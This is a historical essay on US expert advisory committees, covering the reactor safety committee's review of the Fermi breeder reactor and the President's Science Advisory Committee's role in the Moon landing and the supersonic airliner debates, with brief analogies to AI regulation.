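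In November 1955 scientists ran EBR-I with much less coolant than usual, knowing that the fuel might melt. The operator misunderstood an order and began shutting the reactor down by the slower of two methods. The chief scientist then hit the faster control. The incident lasted about two seconds, but part of the core melted.

The Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities and manufacturers led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison, wanted to build a far larger breeder at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, named after Enrico Fermi, would produce 100 megawatts of electricity.

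### The letter of June 1956

The committee heard the company's case on 3 June 1956 and wrote to the Commission's general manager, Kenneth Fields, three days later. It found "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the company could run the reactor at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public, though it had seen no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe. The table lists the main gaps and the committee's advice on each.

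| Missing evidence | What the committee advised |
|---|---|
| Why EBR-I became unstable, and proof that the new design could not behave the same way | Test a new EBR-I core built to keep its fuel rods from bowing, and simulate how the new reactor would respond to changes in power |
| Whether the reactor's self-correcting effects would prevent a meltdown in any conceivable conditions | More simulations and experiments, followed by a gradual start-up |
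| Whether the containment building would hold if melted fuel collected and restarted the chain reaction | Theoretical work and mechanical mock-ups. If these did not settle the matter, turn EBR-II, the government's next breeder, into a true prototype |

The company hoped to operate the plant in 1959 or 1960. The committee doubted that the evidence would be available by then unless the Commission expanded its own research, and thought it "impossible to say" whether even a larger effort would be enough. But it did not tell the Commission to refuse a construction permit.

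The wording was a compromise. Brooks told the Commission's staff that he was among the optimists, with about 95 per cent confidence in the proposed experiments, while some colleagues had as little as 50 per cent. Some members wanted a prototype built at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. Brooks gave the best argument for a prototype in a later letter. He wrote that specific questions could be answered piece by piece, but new technology always brought surprises, many of which might be "matters of apparently trivial detail" that nevertheless affected safety.

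Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the danger and leave the Commission to decide how much risk the programme was worth. This was a sensible division of responsibility, but it meant that people could read the letter either as a warning not to build or as a list of research to finish before the reactor ran.

### The permit

The company had already spent $8 million, and more than a month before the committee met, it had chosen 8 August for the groundbreaking ceremony. On 28 June Strauss told a House subcommittee that he planned to attend, although his agency had not yet decided whether to grant the permit.

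Price's staff accepted that the evidence was missing but were more hopeful about getting it. In July the company promised to run many of the tests the committee wanted, and the staff also expected a larger government research programme to help. They recommended a construction permit, with the safety problems to be solved before the company could get an operating licence.

The commissioners approved the permit on 1 August by three votes to one. Thomas Murray voted against it after McCullough confirmed that his own view had not changed. Another commissioner, Harold Vance, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit on so little assurance, but argued that waiting might delay a very important programme. He thought the chances of solving the problems were very good.

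The Commission may not have rejected its advisers' advice. A week later McCullough told the committee that the Commission had not gone against them, because it had tied the project to the research programme. He called the result "temporarily a happy solution". The Commission accepted most of the advice about research, but took the risk that the research would provide answers only after the company had built the plant.

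### The withheld letter

The letter became public in part because Murray wanted more money for research. On 29 June he read its conclusions to the House subcommittee. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, about the letter. Mazuzan and Walker note that Murray often clashed with Strauss and that Anderson and Strauss had long feuded. Murray and Anderson's party also wanted the government to build power reactors itself. These motives do not make the safety concern false, but without them the letter might not have become public.

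When Anderson asked for the full text, the Commission sent it on 13 July with a request to keep it "administratively confidential". The Joint Committee sent it back. Anderson told the governor of Michigan what it contained, but the Commission refused to give the governor a copy. Its officials argued that publication would make advisers less frank and that outsiders would misread one document from a long exchange. They also feared setting a precedent for releasing other internal papers.

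That defence failed in October, when the commissioners learned that Price had given the company a copy of the letter in mid-June. They released the letter and admitted that their request for confidentiality had been a mistake. The company had been able to read the full warning for almost four months before the state where it was building could.

### The unions' lawsuit

At the end of August 1956 three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the permit. Anderson had suggested this to Walter Reuther, leader of the car workers' union. The unions supported nuclear power but preferred public to private ownership, and 1956 was an election year. The Commission granted them a hearing but refused to stop construction in the meantime.

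The hearing, which ran from January to August 1957, gave the public its first detailed view of a dispute over reactor safety. Four members of the safety committee said under questioning that they still stood by the letter, although research had advanced. The unions could not find nuclear experts to testify for them voluntarily. Shortly before the hearing, Price had warned the Commission's consultants that appearing at it might break conflict-of-interest laws. Fields later narrowed the warning, but too late to help the unions.

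The Commission upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in a final decision in May 1959. It promised not to license the plant to operate until it was satisfied that the committee's questions had been answered. The unions argued that the money spent on the plant would create irresistible pressure to let it run. The commissioners called this "quite absurd", because the company had accepted the financial risk from the start.

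In June 1960 a federal appeals court sided with the unions by two votes to one, holding that the Commission needed the same assurance of safety before construction as before operation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), without deciding whether this reactor was safe. Justice William Brennan wrote that the Commission had to make some finding on safety before construction but could leave the definitive one until later. He reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve a problem while building the plant.

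Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. He read the Act as treating a construction permit as a kind of licence, with no separate, lower safety standard. He also argued that once a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant" rather than the public. A similar problem arises when an AI developer buys the hardware for a training run before anyone has reviewed the plan.

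### What Congress changed in 1957

Congress acted long before the courts had finished. Anderson had ordered a study of how the Commission licensed reactors, and in March 1957 he introduced a bill to change the process. The Commission had resisted his main ideas. Its officials expected public hearings to cause delay and public reports to discourage candour, and Fields warned that the Commission would have less authority over a committee established by statute.

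Anderson succeeded by attaching his proposals to a bill the Commission badly wanted. Private insurers would cover only part of the cost of a nuclear accident, and General Electric told Congress it would stop work on a large power station unless the government covered more. The bill became law as the Price-Anderson Act on 2 September 1957. Some insurers and manufacturers supported Anderson's proposals, partly because a more open process might increase public confidence in the industry.

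During the same debate, Congress received a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of major reactor accidents. It considered a hypothetical reactor beside a large body of water and about 30 miles from a major city, a setting much like Lagoona Beach. The worst-case estimate was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Some experts refused to estimate the likelihood of a major release of radioactivity. Others gave figures between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year, a ten-thousandfold range. The study warned that these probability figures had no demonstrable basis in fact.

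Under the new law:

- The safety committee existed by statute, with up to 15 members.
- It had to review every application for a power reactor or a test reactor.
- Its report on each application became public.
- The Commission had to hold a public hearing on each application.

The Atomic Energy Commission then drew up changes to its licensing rules to provide for these reviews and hearings. The committee was now guaranteed a chance to be heard and a public record of its advice, but it could not block a licence. Representative Chet Holifield proposed an amendment barring the Commission from granting a licence after an adverse report from the committee, which he said would give it "some teeth". The House rejected the amendment overwhelmingly.

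### A public report with a dissent

Two months later, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards used the new procedure for a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio, proposed by the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the forerunner of NASA. The reactor's purposes included testing nuclear fuel until it failed or nearly failed. The safeguards committee addressed its report, *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), directly to Strauss as chairman.

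The committee concluded that the agency could run the reactor there without appreciable hazard only by restricting the experiments. The restrictions might be costly and rule out some of the tests the agency wanted the reactor for, so a less populated site would be more useful. The committee also doubted that engineers could easily prove and maintain the very low leakage rate planned for the containment vessel. It warned that a period of safe operation, or the needs of national defence, might create pressure to loosen the restrictions.

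One member, Abel Wolman, agreed with all this but added signed remarks recommending against the site. He thought it unrealistic to expect officials to hold back experiments that mattered to national defence, and did not want the government to accept a location merely because an applicant had chosen it.

The report was much easier to interpret than the 1956 letter. It listed the restrictions, explained why they might weaken and showed where a member went further than the rest. In 1956, Brooks had explained the committee's differences privately. The Commission had feared that publication would make the advisers timid. It had not noticeably done so, though one letter cannot settle the matter. Publication did not give the advisers control either, and NASA later ran the reactor at the Sandusky site.

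### The fuel melting of October 1966

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards eventually approved the Fermi reactor. Its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (October 1962) stated that new data had removed the committee's reservations of 1955 and 1956. The data came from fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union and from two new cores in EBR-I. They covered the main questions in the 1956 letter, including the reactor's response to heat, the distortion of its core and its containment. The committee at first approved operation at only one megawatt of heat, then raised the limit to 200 megawatts in November 1964.

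On 5 October 1966 two of the reactor's fuel assemblies partly melted because a loose piece of zirconium plate had blocked the flow of sodium into part of the core. No abnormal release of radioactivity reached the surrounding area.

The accident only partly vindicates the 1956 advice. The committee had worried most about an unstable chain reaction, which did not cause the melting. It had also asked whether melted fuel might collect and break the containment, which did not happen. The committee had withdrawn its reservations four years before the accident and had approved full power, so its review had also missed the fault.

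Brooks's warning about surprises from trivial details fits the accident much better. A prototype might have exposed the problem, but only if it had the same part and that part came loose there first. EBR-II, the closest thing to a prototype, was a different design.

The committee was more clearly right about the schedule. It had doubted that enough evidence would exist by 1959 or 1960, and it did not approve even very low power until late 1962. Its caution also had some effect, because the Commission and the company did much of the research it had requested. The record does not settle Douglas's fear about momentum. It does not show that the money already spent forced the later approvals, and it cannot show that the plant would have been treated the same way if it had not yet been built.

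In December 1969 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards approved a restart for a limited series of tests (*Report on Enrico Fermi 1*, 1969). The company had fitted guards to protect the coolant flow and installed new equipment to detect faults. The committee thought longer operation, or a different fuel, might require a broader review.

### The committee since 2025

Congress later disbanded the Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor safety. The committee continued under the NRC, which some people propose as a model for AI regulation. Its legal position is now being tested.

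On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered a broad reform of the NRC. The order (Federal Register, 2025) requires the agency to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". It also requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The NRC interprets the legal minimum as reviewing new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards.

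The NRC published a rule to carry this out on 17 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule ends the requirement to send the committee licence renewal applications. It also ends the committee's regular reviews of the agency's safety research, and its right to recommend new rules and receive a reply within 90 days. Most American advisory committees have no right to a reply. The NRC can still ask the committee for particular reviews. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026.

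In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change as consistent with the committee's mission, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says it will focus expertise where it matters most. Nieh's argument is a good one, because a committee of nine part-time experts adds more to the review of a first-of-its-kind reactor than to a routine renewal, and a new design like Fermi's would still go before it. The financial case is weaker, since the NRC expects to save less than $400,000 a year.

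The main loss is that the committee can no longer raise problems the agency has not asked about. Other checks inside the NRC have also weakened. In FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell reports that the agency lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior specialists, and hired only 59. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators asked the NRC to explain what role the safety committee had played in preparing 27 sets of rule changes.

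The president could order cuts to the committee's wider work, but the 1957 law still requires the NRC to send it applications for new reactors. A bill that would write the order's limits into law has passed the House and awaits action in the Senate. Democrats objected in July to the bill's limits on independent review (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). If the bill passes, a later president could not restore the committee's former role by executive order alone.

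## The President's science advisers on the Moon landing and the supersonic airliner, 1961–1973

In November 1957, two months after Congress gave the reactor safety committee a basis in law, President Eisenhower moved another group of outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. It had the direct route to the president that the General Advisory Committee had lacked in 1949, but no statute protected it. Its members questioned two projects meant to show American technical leadership, the Moon landing and a supersonic airliner. Presidents went ahead with both, but one adviser took his criticisms of the airliner to Congress, which cut off its funding in 1971. President Nixon abolished the committee in early 1973.

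### A committee inside the White House

The committee grew out of an obscure group that advised the Office of Defense Mobilization, an agency that planned for war. In 1954 that group's contact with Eisenhower led to a 42-man panel on surprise attack, led by James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Garwin (2012), in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee, its Panels, and Other Modes*, credits the panel with originating the U-2 spy plane and the first reconnaissance satellites. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower turned to the same circle and made Killian the committee's chairman and his full-time science adviser.

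The President's Science Advisory Committee had eighteen members, scientists and engineers who served staggered four-year terms, held high-level security clearances and met in Washington for two days a month. About a dozen panels of 10 to 15 people did the detailed work, and most panel members did not sit on the committee itself. According to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an appendix to Primack and von Hippel's 1974 book on science advising, the committee's main purpose was to check the sometimes self-serving recommendations that agencies sent to the president. The science adviser's staff of a dozen or so scientists, which became the Office of Science and Technology in 1962, helped the committee. Members largely avoided campaigning for research funds because they saw this as a conflict of interest.

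The president's science advisers were effective when the president wanted to listen. Eisenhower and Kennedy declined to deploy a defence against ballistic missiles after their advisers judged the technology inadequate. In 1967 President Johnson heard the same objection from nearly every past science adviser and Pentagon research director, but approved a system under pressure from Congress and the military.

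The committee was also less visible than its position suggests. In 1969 Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who served two terms on it, wrote that its involvement in many matters had been "almost accidental". He gave the example of Chester Cooper, who had worked on Vietnam for the president's national security adviser without learning that the committee existed, even though three of its panels were working intensively on the war at the time.

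### The Wiesner report and Kennedy's decision

In December 1960, before Kennedy took office, a panel of the committee told Eisenhower that landing people on the Moon would cost roughly $26–38 billion and that science alone could not justify sending people into space. Eisenhower did not fund a landing.

On 10 January 1961 a group under Jerome Wiesner, an MIT electrical engineer and member of the committee, gave President-elect Kennedy a broader review of the space programme. The Wiesner report covered missiles, large rockets, space science, practical uses of satellites and the management of the programme. Its section on human spaceflight focused on Project Mercury, the effort to put one American into orbit. The group advised Kennedy to stop presenting Mercury as the country's main aim in space. It expected the Soviet Union to orbit a person first, because Soviet rockets were more powerful,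 and warned that the public would blame Kennedy if an astronaut died. It wanted more attention to scientific and practical satellites and faster work on large rockets. Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser.

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, and within days an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson to find a space project that promised dramatic results and in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. James Webb, the head of NASA, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended a Moon landing, largely for national prestige. Kennedy proposed it to Congress on 25 May. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, took part in the discussions, but the President's Science Advisory Committee as a body had little to do with the decision.

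The scientists answered a different question from the one that mattered to Kennedy. They thought the public's fascination with astronauts was a mistake that the president should correct, but he saw it as a reason to go. Their expertise was also little help in judging what a landing would do for American prestige. Their record was mixed on the points where it did help. They were right that the Soviet Union would be first into orbit, and the landing programme cost about $25 billion, close to the bottom of the 1960 estimate. But their fear of a disaster in Mercury proved too strong, since all six astronauts who flew in it came home safely.

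### The dispute over lunar orbit rendezvous

Once Kennedy had set the goal, the advisers could still question the method. NASA had three main options:

- **Direct flight:** one enormous rocket sends a single spacecraft to the Moon's surface and back.
- **Earth orbit rendezvous:** smaller rockets launch the parts or fuel separately, and the crew's craft sets out once they have joined up near the Earth.
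- **Lunar orbit rendezvous:** the main craft stays in orbit around the Moon while a small lander takes two astronauts down and then returns to it.

In July 1962 NASA announced that it preferred lunar orbit rendezvous. The heat shield and the fuel for the trip home would stay in orbit around the Moon, so the lander could be light and a single Saturn V rocket could launch the whole mission. NASA expected this to be cheaper and quicker than the alternatives.

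Wiesner, his staff and the committee's panel on space vehicles objected to joining two spacecraft near the Moon. Nobody had yet done this even in Earth orbit, and a failure would strand the astronauts about 240,000 miles from help. The advisers also thought assembly in Earth orbit would be more useful for later military and civilian missions, and they wanted NASA to reconsider a direct flight with a crew of two. The disagreement became public on 11 September, when Wiesner argued with Webb and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun in front of Kennedy and reporters in Huntsville, Alabama.

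The advisers persuaded NASA to do more studies comparing the methods, including one of the two-person flight, but NASA confirmed its choice in October. Kennedy left the decision with Webb, who was responsible for the programme, and in November NASA chose a company to build the lander.

Six crews landed on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and every lander got back to its main craft, despite the advisers' worry about rendezvous. In April 1970, after an explosion crippled Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon, its crew used the lander as a lifeboat and survived; a direct flight would not have carried a separate lander. This record does not show that the other methods would have failed, and the advisers' worry was reasonable in 1962, more than three years before anyone had tried docking. But NASA's engineers had studied the problem in far more depth than a part-time panel could.

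### An airliner with conditions for stopping

Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic airliner on 5 June 1963. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and Pan American, the leading US overseas airline, had taken options to buy it. Primack and von Hippel's *The Supersonic Transport* (1974) attributes the decision to fear among officials and the industry that the United States would lose prestige, exports and a market it dominated. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates the government used, had already found "no economic justification" for such a programme.

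Unlike the Moon landing, the airliner programme came with stated grounds for abandoning it. Kennedy told Congress that the programme had three main dangers: engineers might not solve the technical problems, the aircraft might not be profitable, and its sonic booms might disturb people too much. A sonic boom is the explosive noise of the shock wave from an aircraft flying faster than sound. People hear it along the whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide.

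The first advisers to review the programme after that were mostly officials. In 1964 President Johnson set up a committee under McNamara that included the heads of NASA, the CIA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the project. The National Archives' *What Happened to the American SST?* quotes McNamara telling the committee's first meeting that he had "no confidence" that the design would ever lead to a profitable airliner. The committee found that the manufacturers' proposals met neither the economic nor the technical standards. Yet it recommended more design contracts and studies, and a year later, extending the contracts by another 18 months.

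Tests on the public were discouraging too. In 1964 the FAA exposed the 300,000 people of Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. Although 73 per cent of those polled at the end thought they could learn to live with the booms, more than 15,000 people had complained and almost 5,000 had filed claims for broken glass and plaster. These booms were milder than the airliner's would be.

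Boeing won the contract with a wing that could swing back in flight, but dropped that design because the machinery was too heavy. The FAA accepted a larger and louder aircraft so that it would be profitable. An official had already told a reporter in 1966 that "we are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom". The table, which draws on Primack and von Hippel, shows how much the design changed. Sonic booms are given as the extra air pressure they cause, in pounds per square foot.

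| Feature | Kennedy's objective, 1963 | Later Boeing design |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 350,000 pounds | 750,000 pounds |
| Boom while cruising | Below 1.5 | 2 |
| Boom while accelerating | Below 2 | 3.5 |
| Engine noise | No louder than existing international jets | Far louder than any modern jet, to the side of the runway |

Kennedy's own proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 to nearby thunder or an explosion.

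### The two reviews of 1969

Nixon ordered a reassessment of the supersonic airliner when he took office in January 1969. A committee of senior officials from several departments divided the work among panels, which reported within about a month. The environmental panel concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic booms intolerable, and that noise around airports would provoke complaints and lawsuits. It also wanted much more research on the water vapour the aircraft would leave in the upper atmosphere. The economic panel doubted the airliner could compete with ordinary jets. Another panel thought Concorde might fail, which undercut the main argument for matching it.

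The second review was more independent of the departments. Nixon had asked his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, for an "independent assessment". DuBridge had signed the 1949 report against the hydrogen bomb. He convened a panel of outside experts under Garwin, who had long studied the aircraft for the government. After reviewing the aircraft's economics and environmental effects, the panel was much blunter than the officials had been, and advised Nixon to end the development contracts and withdraw government support from the prototype. DuBridge sent the report to the president with his own evaluation. In March he had written to the chairman of the officials' committee that the government should not subsidise a device with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance".

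On 23 September 1969 Nixon announced that the supersonic airliner programme would go ahead, because he wanted the country to keep its lead in air transport. The advice he had received was divided, with airlines and aeronautical experts giving more favourable analyses. In 1963 Kennedy had named three dangers as conditions for stopping the programme, but this did not bind anyone to stop it, and Primack and von Hippel point out that all three had occurred by the time of Nixon's announcement.

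Nixon's one concession was a promise that the aircraft would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. The following August he told a group of schoolchildren that by 1980 they would fly from Washington to Los Angeles in an hour and a half, which would require supersonic flight over the country.

### How officials described the advice

The administration kept both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin forced the release of the officials' review in the autumn of 1969, but could not get the Garwin report. The Garwin report's main recommendation was to end the programme, but DuBridge wrote to Reuss in April 1970 that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical" of the programme.

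William Magruder, who ran the project at the Department of Transportation, went further that August. He told a Senate committee that there was no evidence the aircraft would significantly harm the atmosphere or the environment, and that this had been the considered opinion of the government's scientific advisers over the previous five years. Von Hippel and Primack (1972) compared this statement in *Science* with the findings on sonic booms and airport noise and called it extremely misleading. Magruder's statement contradicted the advisers on noise, but it was partly defensible on the upper atmosphere, where they had asked for research rather than predicted damage.

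Officials could also mislead by publishing only the advice that supported their case. Late in the debate they released a report in which advisers said that noise suppressors could make the engines tolerable near airports, but published nothing about how the suppressors would affect the aircraft's performance. Von Hippel and Primack write that the suppressors would have weighed roughly as much as the passengers and cargo together, which threatened the aircraft's already doubtful economics.

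Scientists as well as officials caused confusion. In 1968 a National Academy of Sciences panel worded a report so badly that The New York Times prepared a story headed "Sonic Boom Damage Called 'Very Small'". The panel had meant that one boom was unlikely to damage any particular building. Von Hippel and Primack calculated that 400 aircraft flying over the country every day would cause about a billion dollars of damage a year. Academy members petitioned for a correction, which appeared only in the Academy's newsletter.

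DuBridge's position shows the strain on a full-time adviser. In April 1970 Senator William Proxmire, an opponent of the airliner, asked the members of the officials' committee whether they had changed their minds. All but DuBridge replied that their views were substantially the same. DuBridge said he now had faith that American industry would solve the problems, and he told another member of Congress that he was "a soldier" and would support the president's decision. Nixon replaced him that September with Edward David, a physicist from Bell Laboratories, who campaigned for the aircraft.

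### Garwin's testimony and the votes

DuBridge had mentioned the report in public, so congressional committees knew to invite Garwin to testify. He gave his personal view, supported it with public sources and did not discuss the report.

Garwin described how the FAA had weakened its specifications each time Boeing missed them, until it was doubtful whether the aircraft would even fit existing airfields. His best-known point was that the airliner would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. It would produce 125 perceived noise decibels, against 108 for a jumbo jet that met the standard of the time. The comparison is correct for sound energy, because an increase of 10 on this scale means ten times the energy, so an increase of 17 means about 50 times. But it exaggerates what people would hear. They judge an increase of 10 as only about twice as loud, so the airliner would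 sound a little over three times as loud as one jumbo jet. The Department of Transportation disputed Garwin's figure, but its technical witnesses agreed with him.

Garwin then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members of Congress. Another insider, Russell Train, also gave damaging testimony in May 1970. Train had served on the officials' committee and now chaired Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality. He and a colleague warned that 500 supersonic aircraft might increase the water in part of the upper atmosphere by 50 to 100 per cent and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. A Proxmire aide said their warning gave a "stamp of seriousness" to a concern people had dismissed as a scare story.

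Support in Congress collapsed within about 15 months:

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| Late 1969 | Congress approves the money by wide margins |
| May 1970 | The House approves it by 176 votes to 172 |
| December 1970 | The Senate rejects it by 52 votes to 41 |
| March 1971 | Both houses vote against further funding |

The government had spent nearly a billion dollars since 1963.

### The lawsuit over the Garwin report

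Two environmentalists, Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and Lloyd Tupling of the Sierra Club, sued for the Garwin report under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. The White House aide John Ehrlichman had already refused to give it to Reuss, saying it contained opinions and recommendations prepared for the president. A district court dismissed the suit, reasoning that the Office of Science and Technology was simply part of the president's staff, to which the Act did not apply.

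The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling on 13 April 1971. In *Soucie v. David*, Chief Judge David Bazelon (1971) reasoned that the office was itself an agency because it did more than advise the president. Congress had also made it responsible for evaluating federal science programmes, a duty it had inherited from another agency. The report was therefore an agency record. The government could still withhold advice and recommendations, but it could withhold facts only if they were inseparable from the policy discussion. Bazelon sent the case back to the lower court to decide which parts of the report the government had to release.

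The lower court never had to decide, because David released the whole report on 17 August, about five months after Congress had ended the programme. In a letter reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971), he described the report as one part of a full review and wrote that other reviews had recommended continuing, "in contrast to one recommendation of this report". He did not mention that the officials' panels had also been highly unfavourable. The case set a precedent for obtaining scientific studies from the executive branch, but the report's release came too late to inform the votes on the airliner.

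### How much the advice contributed

The two reviews failed as confidential advice, since Nixon read them and went ahead with the airliner anyway. Publishing expert findings was not enough either, because the officials' review was public by the time Congress voted in late 1969 and made almost no difference to the result.

Public opposition grew enormously over the following year. William Shurcliff, a physicist working in his spare time, had founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. It had about 4,000 members, and the public bought more than 100,000 copies of his handbook on the subject. In 1970 a coalition of environmental groups began to lobby in Washington, and candidates in that year's elections took up the issue. Senator Warren Magnuson, from Boeing's home state, led the airliner's supporters. One of his aides explained that trading votes does not work once the whole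 country is watching. In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman attributes the airliner's defeat mainly to the booms and the citizens' movement.

Cost mattered at least as much by the end. Primack and von Hippel conclude that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money in a weak economy, and that expert testimony on the aircraft's poor prospects "clinched the case". They wanted more scientists to speak in public, so they had some reason to rate the experts' influence highly. Appeals to prestige and foreign rivalry had won support for the Moon landing in 1961, but Horwitch, in an article on Concorde's role in the American programme, writes that they had lost their power by the end of the airliner debate, perhaps for the first time in a project of this kind.

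These explanations overlap, because the citizens' movement was partly a movement of experts. Shurcliff took many of his technical arguments from Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aeronautical engineer. Neither man needed secret information. Garwin and Train added credibility, because they had reviewed the programme for the president who was defending it. The lawyer for the plaintiffs in the Soucie case thought that a 90-minute conversation with Garwin did most to turn Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire against the aircraft, though McIntyre's was only one vote in a Senate majority of eleven.

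Garwin's testimony probably helped to defeat a programme that was already vulnerable. On its own, it would probably have had no more effect than the documents released in 1969. It is harder to say whether the opponents could have won without any insiders. They had good public evidence, but the contest was still close when the House voted in May 1970, before opinion moved further.

The economic advice has held up well. Concorde and its Soviet rival, the Tu-144, needed massive subsidies, and Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* counts only 20 Concordes and 17 Tu-144s. British Airways made money flying Concorde, but it had paid far less than the list price for its aircraft. The atmospheric warnings were less accurate. By 1974 researchers thought that water vapour might matter less than Train had feared, and nitrogen oxides from the engines much more.

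### Whether a president's adviser may testify

Garwin compared himself to a lawyer with many clients. He was not a full-time member of the administration, so he felt free to advise Congress too, as long as he did not use what he had learned in confidence. He argued that few people understood these programmes, and that Congress needed those people's experience as much as the president did.

Many advisers disagreed. A former presidential science adviser told The Harvard Crimson (*Presidential Advisors*) that he had taken the job as the president's assistant and could not have opposed the president. He thought part-time committee members had much less obligation, but said most people still considered it bad taste for them to join a public debate. Some had criticised Garwin for doing so.

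Advisers had reasons besides loyalty to stay silent. A president who expects his advisers to oppose him in public may stop asking them hard questions or appoint more compliant people, and an adviser who speaks out may then lose the chance to prevent later mistakes. Silence can also be defended on democratic grounds, because voters elect the president to make these decisions and can hold him responsible for them, whereas nobody elects his advisers. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who agreed with the result in the Soucie case, added that officials need frank advice and will not get it if every recommendation may become public.

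Primack and von Hippel's *The Advisor's Dilemma* (1974) answers several of these points. They argue that a lawyer's duty of confidence makes sense when both sides have lawyers, but the president had nearly all the scientific advisers and Congress and the public had few. They add that elections every four years are too blunt a check on decisions about a particular aircraft or pesticide, and that citizens cannot defend their interests without the facts. They take the loss of influence more seriously, but think advisers overestimate what they will achieve later because they compare the difficulties of the present fight with untested hopes. They cite a scientist who helped lead a secret 1966 study that found the bombing of North Vietnam ineffective. The bombing continued, and he resigned from all his advisory posts, saying he had been "a dupe".

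Primack and von Hippel proposed that advisers should have a duty to warn the public about policies that may threaten health and welfare, and a duty to speak out when misrepresented or suppressed information is holding back public debate. The second duty is easier to defend, because an official who publicly cites his advisers' authority can hardly object when they explain what they meant. In 1970, the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told senators that a committee's report supported the administration's missile defence system, and two of the committee's members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, contradicted him. A general duty to warn leaves each adviser to decide what counts as a threat, and scientists are not always right, as the lunar rendezvous dispute shows.

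Wilkey offered a narrower rule, under which the panel's members could properly give Congress or the press their opinions of the aircraft as long as they did not disclose exactly what they had told the president. This rule protects a panel's documents better than its conclusions, which anyone who heard Garwin testify could guess. It also works only where enough evidence is public. Garwin could rely on published contracts and noise figures, but a critic of a secret weapon may have no evidence he is free to cite.

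Another remedy is to publish the advice before the decision, so that no adviser has to break ranks. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency, came to this view after outside scientists criticised a leaked advisory report and the agency rejected the report's recommendations. Primack and von Hippel's *Toward an Open Advisory System* (1974) quotes a statement in which he accepted that he had to lay scientific advice "on the table" for other scientists and the public to examine before he decided.

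Nixon had once approved of his science advisers testifying to Congress. Members of the science advisory committee asked DuBridge whether they should resign before telling Congress what they thought of missile defence. According to Garwin, DuBridge asked Nixon and reported that they should stay, because Congress needed their personal views.

### The end of the committee

In early 1973 Nixon abolished both the committee and the Office of Science and Technology. He transferred some of the science adviser's duties to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. Nixon described this as part of a plan to cut the president's staff. He said the departments now had better scientists of their own and the foundation had matured enough to coordinate and evaluate federal research.

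This argument had some merit, since the committee had tried from the beginning to build up scientific leadership inside the departments. But in Garwin's experience, the departments' scientists did not make the committee unnecessary. The change also revived an old problem. The foundation had evaluated federal science programmes until 1962, when Kennedy took that job away, arguing that an agency could not properly judge others of equal rank.

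Garwin thinks that the conflict over missile defence probably contributed to Nixon's decision to abolish the committee, and that White House staff were undoubtedly unhappy about his testimony on the airliner. The best evidence is a note that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote on a memorandum about missile defence: "We must get PSAC [the committee] out of strategy." The note shows that Kissinger wanted to exclude the committee from his field, but not that Nixon abolished it for that reason. Garwin's view also carries less weight because he was a party to the quarrel. The timing counts against simple revenge for the airliner, since Congress had ended that programme nearly two years earlier and Garwin kept his seat until his second term ended.

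Whatever the motive, Nixon could close the whole committee without having to dismiss anyone for giving unwelcome advice, because it existed only as long as the president wanted it. President Ford later restored a White House science office, this time through an act of Congress, but he did not restore the committee of outside advisers. Garwin went on advising the government for decades.

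## The 1966 report that cut American funding for machine translation

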